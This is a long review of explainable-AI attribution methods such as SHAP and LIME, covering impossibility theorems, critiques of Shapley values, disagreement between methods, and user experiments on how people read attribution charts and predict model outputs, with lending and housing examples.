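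They also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof. The three properties that Lundberg and Lee require do not single out Shapley values, because a method that always reveals the features in the same order has them too. If that order were debt, missed payment, job tenure, the method would attribute +10 to debt, +30 to the missed payment and −4 to job tenure. The proof also needs symmetry, which means that two features get the same attribution if they make the same difference to every group of other features.

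Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods in artificial settings where the correct explanations were known. According to their conference abstract, correlation between features affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did, and quality fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME.

### Predicting what a change would do

People often want to use a list to answer what-if questions, such as whether the risk would fall if the applicant earned more. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of model, SHAP cannot guarantee a useful answer to such questions.

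Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for additivity. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would produce alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the background lies outside the range of changes the reader is asking about.
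- The model comes from a family flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near this case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Reasonably complex neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not.

An invented example with one feature shows how the proof works. An applicant earns £40,000. Half of the background applicants earn £20,000 and the other half earn £60,000. Two models predict these risks, with straight lines between the points:

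| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 26% | 26% |
| £38,000 | 22% | 18% |
| £40,000 | 20% | 20% |
| £42,000 | 18% | 22% |
| £60,000 | 20% | 20% |

Both models have a baseline of 23%, so income gets −3 in both. But a small pay rise would lower the predicted risk in model A and raise it in model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a model can have any attribution whatever its behaviour near the applicant. Changing the model's predictions for people very different from the applicant is enough to produce the desired attribution.

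The theorem's conclusion, that a reader can do no better than random guessing, has a precise meaning. Suppose the reader has a rule for deciding from the attributions whether risk rises or falls with income. Specificity is how often the rule is right about models where risk rises, and sensitivity is how often it is right about models where risk falls. Both refer to the models on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

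specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, while always answering "falls" achieves 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. No rule based on the attributions can offer a better guarantee across the whole family of models. A person with a SHAP chart for an actual model may still be right more than half the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues examine less extreme cases, including a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x, where a is random. Under certain assumptions about the background, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of these curves.

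They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they checked whether attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to chance in almost every test. On the five tabular datasets, LIME and two methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better, which makes sense because they measure how the output changes near the case. On the three image datasets, no method did much better than chance.

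These findings are a serious problem for using SHAP to give advice, but less of a problem for using it to describe how a case differs from the background. The −3 for income is correct in both models, because the applicant's risk is 3 points below the average. The mistake is to treat it as a prediction of what a pay rise would do. Researchers do make this kind of inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

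*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes attributions for groups of features, raises a different objection, that the theorem is unsurprising because nobody should expect a simple list to capture a highly non-linear model. This seems overstated, since models A and B consist of only a few straight lines. The paper also proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for grouped attributions.

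The simplest way to answer a specific what-if question is to run the model again. A lender who wants to know what a £2,000 rise would do can enter £42,000 and read the new prediction. Broader questions need more runs. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether changing ten features by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

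### Irrelevant features with large attributions

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, criticise Shapley values using a logical definition of relevance. They look for sets of features that, when held at their current values, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

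An invented risk model shows how Shapley values can conflict with this definition. The model assigns a 20% risk to everyone without a credit history. Among people with a history, it assigns 10% to those with savings and 50% to those without. The four combinations of history and savings are equally common, so the baseline is 25%.

Consider an applicant who has savings but no credit history. The lack of a history guarantees the 20%, so it is the only relevant feature. SHAP nevertheless gives savings −5 and the lack of a history 0:

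| Order | Savings | No credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Savings first (25% → 15% → 20%) | −10 | +5 |
| No credit history first (25% → 20% → 20%) | 0 | −5 |
| **Average** | **−5** | **0** |

Marques-Silva and Huang study models that give yes-or-no answers. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Their paper *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) considers exact Shapley values, so the errors do not come from sampling.

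Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what a reader wants to know. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that predates this dispute, treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as equally valid explanations. Shapley values describe a feature's average importance in the neighbourhood of a case, while minimal sets describe what the model used for that case in isolation. In the savings example, the −5 reflects the large difference that savings make for people with a credit history. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) points out that calculating a Shapley value requires sets of features other than the minimal sufficient ones, so the value cannot summarise the minimal sets.

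In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values will necessarily give decision-makers misleading information about arbitrarily many models. They answer the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist by saying that they use the well-established one, from Lundberg and Lee among others.

That goes further than the proofs, which show only that such models exist. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* does not establish how common they are. The proofs also involve no readers, so whether a misleading list leads people to worse conclusions has to be tested separately. Still, a loan officer who relied on a correctly calculated SHAP list to tell the applicant that savings were the deciding factor would be wrong.

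### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Because the methods measure different things, their lists for the same prediction often conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees said two lists disagreed if they had different top features, ranked those features differently or gave them opposite signs. Twenty-four thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable.

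Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They used LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on the model's slope to explain models trained on four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two lists have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts only features that also have the same position in both lists.

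The methods disagreed most on the news articles, where the features were words. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The data on defendants had only seven features, but 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked them in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement looked better for this dataset, but any two top-5 lists drawn from seven features must have at least three in common. Disagreement was generally greater for the data on loan applicants, which had 20 features. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because more features allow more possible rankings.

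Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, and they consistently agreed with each other. Gradient*Input and Integrated Gradients multiply slopes by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline, and they also agreed with each other. The two pairs disagreed strongly. LIME and KernelSHAP do not always conflict. For photographs, where both used patches of the image as features, their feature agreement was 0.95.

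Knowing that the methods measure different things would help people choose between them, but few seem to choose on that basis. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting charts to about two dozen researchers and data scientists and asked which chart they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

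*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This may spare users some confusion, but even when two methods agree, they may leave the reader's question unanswered.

Even a single method can explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next. Hwang and colleagues studied this in SHAP with five types of model and four datasets, two of them about lending. They explained each prediction five times, drawing a new background sample of 100 people each time, and compared every pair of runs. To judge whether a difference was large, they compared it with a reference level from rankings they had partly shuffled at random.

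The attributions differed so little in size that practically no comparison exceeded the reference level. The rankings were much less stable. With one type of neural network, the top three features differed by more than the reference level in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The 49% was for Give Me Some Credit, a large lending dataset with ten features, where even the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. When several attributions are nearly equal, a tiny change is enough to reorder them.

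The problem was less severe on the smaller lending dataset and a diabetes dataset, where the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. High confidence in a prediction did not guarantee a stable list, and on Give Me Some Credit the lists for confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those for uncertain ones.

A common way to stabilise SHAP is to use K-Means clustering to replace the background data with a few typical cases. This made the lists from repeated runs much more alike, but they often differed from the list produced with the full training data. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those in the full-data list by more than the reference level in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

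For tree-based models, TreeSHAP gives the same list on every run if the background sample stays the same, but retraining the model can still change the list. In Hwang and colleagues' two smaller datasets, retraining generally caused more disagreement than drawing a new background sample.

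## Experiments on whether people can read attributions and predict the model

Mathematical results describe what a list of contributions contains, but not how much of it readers use or how often they infer things it doesn't show. Researchers have studied this mainly by asking people to predict a model's output or to answer questions about a chart. In these experiments, people usually find the most important features easily, but they gain much less ability to predict the model, and many overestimate how much they have understood.

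### Predicting the output for new cases

A forward-simulation test can go wrong in two ways. Showing participants the explanation of the case they have to predict may give away the answer. If the model is right about most of the test cases, participants can also score well by knowing the subject and ignoring the model.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids both problems. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four stages:

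1. Participants studied 16 cases with the correct answers and the model's predictions, but without explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases and could not look back at the first 16.
3. They studied the same 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new cases a second time.

Participants saw the new cases without explanations, so they had to apply what they had learned from other cases. The model was wrong about half of the new cases, so anyone who always gave the true answer would score only 50%.

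In a separate counterfactual test, participants saw a case and the model's prediction for it, and had to say what the model would predict for an edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five features with their weights, plus the constant, the total and the resulting prediction. Anchor gave a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, Prototype showed a similar known case, and Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that would change the prediction. Composite combined all four. The table shows participants' accuracy without explanations and how many percentage points it changed once they had them. Each dataset column combines both tests, and each test column combines both datasets.

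| | Income data | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's 11 points on the income data and Prototype's 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, about one would likely be significant by chance even if no method helped. LIME's 11-point gain also combines the two tests, and its gain in the forward test alone was not significant. LIME probably helped people predict the income model, but the gain could be anywhere from 2 to 20 points.

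The other results are too imprecise to show that the methods don't work. For LIME on film reviews, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. The experiment also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for part of any improvement. The effect of practice was probably small, because four of the five methods changed accuracy in the forward test by less than 3 points.

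In one example, a model classified a film review as positive. LIME listed five words, all with weights smaller than 0.04, and a constant of 0.91. When Hase and Bansal replaced three of the five words, the prediction became negative. A reader who trusted the weights would have expected almost no change.

The forward test depends heavily on memory as well as understanding. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 explained cases. A loan officer who works with the same model every day would have far more practice and could look back at earlier cases.

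### When prediction is only addition

Many researchers show participants the explanation of the case they have to predict. If the explanation is a complete SHAP list, participants can make the prediction by adding up the attributions. For example, if a lender rejects every applicant whose estimated risk is above 40%, and the baseline is 12%, a participant only has to check whether an applicant's attributions add up to more than 28 points. She could do this even if she couldn't read the feature names. She may not even need to know the baseline. It is the same for every applicant, so after some practice with feedback, she could work out roughly how high the total must be for a rejection.

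Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, showed this without human participants. They trained small neural networks to do the tasks that researchers set for participants, to find out which explanations contain enough information to be worth testing. In the forward-simulation task, the network had to predict the income model's output from a person's details in the same income dataset, with or without an explanation of the model's prediction for that person.

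| Information the network received | Accuracy after 16 training cases | Accuracy after 1,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 82.3% | 88.7% |
| Features and LIME weights | 86.3% | 96.3% |
| Features and everything in LIME's output | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Features and SHAP attributions | 94.5% | 99.3% |

SHAP attributions add up to the prediction, so the network's 99.3% result shows that the prediction can be recovered from the list, but it doesn't show that the list would help anyone understand why the model treats education or age as it does. LIME's full output includes its own estimate of the prediction, which makes the task even easier.

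Chen and colleagues also compare their networks with people, using Hase and Bansal's income results, in which people scored 81.9% with LIME and 70.7% without an explanation. The ranking is the same for networks and people, but the tasks differed. In the forward test, the undergraduates never saw an explanation of a case they had to predict, and the two percentages also include results from the counterfactual test.

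A forward-simulation score for SHAP is hard to interpret without knowing which lists participants could see during the test. This also complicates comparisons of long and short lists, because a top-k list leaves out part of the sum. People may predict the output less accurately from a short list even if they understand the model just as well.

### Questions that a sum does not answer

Adding up contributions does not help someone work out what would happen if a feature changed. Chen and colleagues tested this with 80 online workers, 20 for each kind of explanation. Participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether a longer piece would cost more. Every item had its own pricing model, so nobody could memorise an answer. Participants practised on 15 items with feedback, then answered 15 more without it.

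| Explanation | People's accuracy (95% interval) | Network's accuracy after 1,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% (± 5.6) | 60.3% |
| SHAP | 41.4% (± 6.1) | 64.9% |
| LIME | 69.4% (± 12.4) | 99.7% |

People with SHAP attributions did no better than people with no explanation. The reason is clear in models where the price rises with length up to a point and then falls. If tables are most expensive at 120 cm, tables of 115 cm and 125 cm both cost more than average, so length gets a similar positive attribution for both, even though lengthening the shorter table would raise its price and lengthening the longer one would lower it. LIME's weights for the two tables have opposite signs because they approximate the slope at each table's current length.

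The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the worst case across a family of models. This experiment adds evidence from real readers, who failed with models that had only two features, so the length of the list was not the problem. The smooth price curves suited LIME particularly well, but people's accuracy with it still varied widely. Chen and colleagues believe that many participants, but not all, learned how to use the weights. The network needed only four training cases to reach 92.9%.

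SHAP did better than LIME on a different task, detecting an error in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues took the income dataset and replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, as can happen when missing values are filled in carelessly. They trained half of the models on data with this error, and the task was to identify which ones. The network was right 63.2% of the time with SHAP attributions for one person, 84.0% with attributions for 10 people, and 99.8% with attributions for 100.

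In the corresponding experiment with people, the researchers therefore plotted the attributions of 1,000 cases together. Participants were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP, 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with only the model's predictions. The last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the 27-point gap between it and SHAP probably exaggerates SHAP's benefit. The result is still good evidence that SHAP attributions can reveal something useful about a model when readers see many of them in one plot. A loan officer looking at one applicant's list at a time would have little chance of noticing the same error.

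### Reading the charts

Collaris and colleagues tested whether people could read SHAP charts correctly, in two online experiments with 267 and 279 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. A model predicted the price of a house from 12 features. Each participant saw a SHAP explanation of the prediction for one house as a bar chart, waterfall plot or force plot and answered nine questions about it. They then did the same for another house with a different type of chart.

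Two questions were about importance, such as whether a feature was among the top three contributors. Four were about the direction of an effect, and three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features. The percentages below estimate how often a typical participant would answer correctly. They follow from the coefficients of the statistical model that Collaris and colleagues fitted to their first experiment.

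| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The waterfall plot emphasises additivity, but it had no clear advantage over the bar chart on the additivity questions. People did slightly better with it on the second house, which suggests they needed some practice. Overall, people did worse with the force plot than with the bar chart, mainly when they saw the force plot first.

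The second experiment used a waterfall plot redesigned to run from top to bottom and a force plot redesigned to put positive contributions on the right. Neither change noticeably improved scores. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler than either plot and work about as well.

The low scores for direction and additivity overstate people's difficulty with the charts. One additivity question asked for the smallest set of features that would put the price above a certain value, and many people named a larger set than necessary. If the researchers had accepted larger sets, 52% of participants would have been right. Two of the direction questions asked how the price would change if a feature increased, which a SHAP chart can't show.

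These questions measure how well people read an explanation. Someone could answer all nine correctly and still be unable to predict the price of another house. The experiments also had no group without a chart, so they can show how the charts compare but not whether any of them improves people's understanding of the model.

Familiar feature names make it harder to tell whether people are reading the chart. In a trial run for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) noticed that people relied on their own ideas about features such as crime rates, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5. The model sorted homes into low, medium and high prices. Of the 46 participants, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP. The participants had experience in machine learning or data science, but 34 had never used explanation methods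 such as LIME.

Participants first studied explanations of three low-price homes. They then answered questions about two other low-price homes, such as which two features had the most influence. The model was confident about one of these homes, and the other was close to the decision boundary, where a small change would put it in a different price class. Each correct answer earned two points and each wrong answer lost one. With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 for the clear case to 5.55 for the borderline one. With LIME, the averages were 5.42 and 6.00, which is not a significant difference.

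Jalali and colleagues conclude that SHAP is harder to understand near the decision boundary. That would be a serious weakness, because borderline cases are often where a person's judgment matters most. But they compared only one home near the boundary with one far from it, so anything unusual about either home could have produced the difference. SHAP did much better than LIME for the home far from the boundary, and was not clearly worse for the borderline home.

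In the next task, participants predicted the model's output for two homes that it had put in the wrong price class. They were right in 15 of 44 attempts with SHAP and 20 of 48 with LIME, while guessing among the three classes would be right one time in three. Jalali and colleagues then showed them explanations of further cases near the decision boundary, including some of the model's mistakes. Correct answers rose to 23 of 44 with SHAP and 31 of 48 with LIME. Cases like these may be useful for training new users. However, participants answered the same questions about the same two homes both times, and nobody repeated the task without the extra explanations, so some of the improvement could be due to practice.

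Eight of the 22 people who used SHAP said that the changing scales of its charts had misled them. The software adjusts the scale to each prediction, so the bars can be long even when every contribution is small. In a lending office, a +2 in one applicant's chart could look as large as a +20 in another's. Jalali and colleagues recommend using the same scale in every chart.

### Conclusions the chart does not support

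The most common mistake in the experiments by Collaris and colleagues, made by 91% of participants, was to conclude from the chart for a single house that the predicted price would rise or fall if a feature increased. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants relied on common sense, for example that more crime must make a house cheaper. They see this as a major problem because it confuses what happens in the real world with what the model does. People who assume the sensible relationship may also fail to notice when a model has learned an absurd one.

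Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this kind of over-interpretation in 200 people in the UK. Participants imagined using a health service that estimated their risk of chronic disease from seven measurements, including glucose and body mass index. They saw four kinds of explanation:

- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree
- a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary
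- a counterfactual explanation, in text
- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to determine whether one statement was true, but not the other. The importance chart, for example, showed whether glucose was the most important feature but not whether a higher body mass index would increase the predicted risk, because its bars had no signs.

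People found the importance chart and the map easier to understand than the equation, the tree and the counterfactual, but they were also more likely to draw unjustified conclusions from the chart and the map. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who realised they could not draw one. The models were simple enough for Xuan and colleagues to guarantee that every explanation was accurate, so the mistakes came from how people interpreted the explanations.

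The format may have made over-interpretation look more common than it is. "Cannot infer" was always the correct answer to the unanswerable statements, but survey participants may avoid it because it feels like a failure to answer. That tendency would apply to all four kinds of explanation, so it doesn't easily explain the differences between them. Some of those differences may reflect how tempting particular statements were, since each explanation had its own statements.

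The importance chart also differed from a SHAP list for a single prediction, because it was global and didn't show whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Adding signs would help a reader answer some questions but might also lead to new mistakes. The signs on SHAP's bars are probably one reason so many people in the housing experiments believed they knew what a change would do.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

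In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how complicated things work, but they rate their knowledge lower once they have to explain it. Later researchers found the same effect for bicycles and voting, among other subjects.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion in people who use SHAP (*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, 2021). Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. A spreadsheet listed 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the default risk. Each cell was red or blue according to whether the feature raised or lowered the estimate, with stronger colours for larger attributions. The model used only seven features. Participants could load more requests, sort them, and invent an applicant to see what the model would predict.

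Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 online workers did the tasks on their own. They repeatedly rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the features, a 4 meant they understood the features' relative importance, and a 7 meant they also understood the effects of individual values and possible interactions.

| Average rating | With a moderator | Online, alone |
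|---|---|---|
| After seeing only predictions | (no such stage) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP attributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The SHAP attributions at first made the online workers more confident that they understood the model. By the end, 72% of the online workers and 63% of the moderated group had lowered their confidence ratings. The online workers' final average was lower than before they saw any attributions.

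The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges the model's estimate would fall into, and in the other two they picked the riskiest or safest of three applicants. The moderated group got 2.85 questions right on average and the online workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. So people had learned something, but only enough to get about one more question right than by guessing.

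The clearest sign of an illusion is that the moderated group's ratings dropped after the writing task, before anyone had told them they were wrong. Nearly half of them (19 of 40) lowered their rating when they tried to put their understanding into words. Online workers spent less time on the writing task, and their average hardly changed until they saw their scores. Anyone who learns that they got five or six of eight questions wrong is likely to give a lower rating. The online workers' drop shows that they had been overconfident, but not that SHAP was the main cause, since they had rated themselves at 4.33 without it.

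Chromik and colleagues also had no group that took the test without having seen SHAP attributions, so their experiment cannot show whether the attributions improved people's predictions along with their confidence. All participants were lay users, and professional loan assessors might reason differently.

Six members of the moderated group thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of where they went wrong. They all realised that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. To remember what they had seen, some made up short rules from fragments, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, even though another feature, such as gender, also played a part. Some assumed that an effect would always increase with the feature's value, and called the model illogical when it didn't. These are reasonable ways to summarise many separate explanations,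 but an interaction can make any of them fail without any sign of this in the attribution list.

Participants' ratings are a poor substitute for testing their understanding. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For the income data, the Composite method averaged 5.10, second only to LIME at 5.36, although it improved people's accuracy in predicting the model by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, people who rated an explanation highly were not detectably more likely to predict the edited case correctly. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which of two low-price homes, one clear case and one borderline, had been harder. Fifteen said the clear case, but none of them had answered the questions about the borderline home correctly.

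Collaris and colleagues found that people who considered a chart more informative also tended to answer more questions correctly. The questions were about the chart's contents, which readers can check while answering. People can probably judge whether they can read a chart more easily than whether they could predict the model.

### Whether the explanation or the reader falls short

People may do poorly in these experiments because the explanations lack the information they need, or because they cannot use it. The furniture experiment by Chen and colleagues has an example of each. With SHAP attributions, even the network was right only 64.9% of the time after 1,000 training cases, so the attributions gave readers little useful information. LIME's weights contained almost all the information needed, since the network reached 99.7% with them, but people averaged only 69.4% even after practising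 with feedback.

Low effort may partly explain that shortfall, since the participants were online workers paid $2.50 for a task of about 15 minutes. A loan officer with more training and more at stake might learn to use the weights better, but her lists would also have far more than two features.

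## Experiments on how many features to show

The furniture experiment always used two features and the housing charts always had 12, so neither can show whether readers would have done better with fewer or more. Other researchers have varied how much an explanation contains. They found that extra content slows readers down and can make a model harder to predict, but helps with some tasks. None of them gave people SHAP lists of different lengths for the same predictions, so their results are only indirect evidence of how long such a list should be.

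### Working memory and charts that stay in view

The usual argument for short lists comes from psychology. George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which keeps information available while someone is using it, and Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four. An item can be a familiar group, or chunk. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, give the example of CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA than as nine letters.

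A loan officer doesn't have to memorise an attribution chart, because it is on her screen, so these limits don't directly imply that she can cope with five rows but not with 20. She can compare the first row with the tenth by looking at both again. Working memory limits her when she has to combine rows in her head, for example by keeping a running total. Memory also matters when she tries to apply what she learned from one applicant's chart to the next applicant.

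In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues tested how well people could remember and use a chart explaining a model of house prices. Each participant saw one of three kinds of chart. The fullest had a curve for each feature, showing how the predicted price changes over the feature's range. The simplest had one bar per feature, showing how much the price changes per unit. The third mixed curves and bars. Participants studied their chart for as long as they liked, knowing it would disappear, and then reproduced parts of it from memory. Afterwards the chart came back, and they used it to work out how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another.

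People with the fullest charts took the longest to study them and remembered them least accurately. But when they could look at the chart, they answered the what-if questions most accurately, and people with the simplest charts answered them least accurately.

These were global charts of a model, not SHAP lists, and they differed in the kind of information they gave as well as the amount. People can read the answer to a what-if question directly from a curve, but they have to calculate it from a bar. The participants were also unusually good at reading graphs, since only 398 of the 1,858 people who started the main study passed the screening test.

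In an earlier study with 305 people, Abdul and colleagues varied the number of features from 4 to 12 and measured how long people spent memorising the charts. Each additional bar increased the time by about 5%, assuming that the paper uses natural logarithms. At that rate, 12 bars would take almost 50% longer than 4. The researchers tested only three sizes of chart and fitted a steady trend to them, so they could easily have missed a threshold, such as one at 4 or 7 bars.

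### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The model was a simple weighted sum, and the researchers varied two things about it:

- It used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight (those two plus bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances from the subway and a school).
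- Participants either saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, or saw only its predictions.

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so "two features" means that the model used only two of them. The researchers rounded the predictions and chose apartments for which the two models agreed, with one exception near the end. Differences between the groups therefore had to come from what people knew about the model.

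In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then went through 12 more. For each of the 12, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

People who saw two coefficients were the best at predicting the model's output, unsurprisingly, since they only had to do two multiplications and add the results to a constant. They also seem to have learned the coefficients. In a pilot for a later experiment, before they saw the model's predictions for new apartments, their own estimates were closer to those predictions than other people's were.

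Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw two coefficients deviated from the model's predictions about as much as people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a much larger one is unlikely. Following the model would have helped, because it was more accurate on these apartments than the average participant. People with any version of the model still did better than those without one.

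People who saw eight coefficients were the least accurate at predicting the model's output. They did worse than people who couldn't see how the model worked, even though they had all the information they needed to calculate its output exactly. Their own estimates also strayed furthest from the model's and had the largest errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than their main results, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 people and prices one-tenth as high.

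The number of coefficients may not be the whole reason. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for total rooms, to compensate for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants may have found the negative sign confusing or thought it was a mistake.

### Noticing a gross error

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, because the model did not account for whether three bathrooms made sense in a one-bedroom apartment. Anyone who noticed the odd layout should have given a much lower estimate.

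People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The groups did not differ clearly in how far they moved from the model's price for it, but a later analysis found that people who saw the coefficients ended up further from the true price. People who had no model did best on this apartment.

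The researchers then changed the procedure twice to find out why:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did visible coefficients make the three-bathroom error harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no clear difference with it |

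In the third experiment, participants could revise their first estimates after seeing the model's predictions. The researchers measured how far people moved their estimates towards the model's. If someone first says $1 million, the model predicts $1.4 million and she settles on $1.2 million, she has moved halfway. Again, people who saw two coefficients did not move significantly further than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Seeing the coefficients also no longer made it harder to correct the gross error, perhaps because people had already looked at the apartment carefully for their first estimate.

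The fourth experiment tested this idea using only two-feature models. Half of the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices. With the message, this difference essentially disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a smaller difference may have remained, but it was not statistically significant.

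Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the pattern to information overload, which they say kept people from noticing the strange layout. Anchoring, in which an earlier number influences a later estimate, may also have contributed in the first two experiments. People who saw two coefficients could predict the model's inflated price well, and their prediction was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. The problem remained in the fourth experiment, which had no prediction step, so anchoring on that prediction cannot be the only cause.

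"Overload" seems a strong word for two coefficients. The formula may have distracted people from the apartment instead. The problem came from showing the coefficients, and the number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the error, so this result is not evidence that long lists hide errors.

### Why coefficients are a poor stand-in for SHAP values

A coefficient is the same for every apartment, and the reader must multiply it by the apartment's value for that feature. In a SHAP list, the software has already done the multiplication. If the average apartment had 1.5 bathrooms, a SHAP list for the three-bathroom apartment would show +$525,000 for bathrooms (1.5 extra bathrooms × $350,000), probably at or near the top. Eight such bars are easier to use than eight coefficients, so the poor results with coefficients may not apply to SHAP lists.

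The large bar might also lead a reader to ask why such a small apartment has three bathrooms. But a list for the two-feature model would not mention bedrooms, because the model does not use them, so the reader would have to look beyond the list to see what was wrong.

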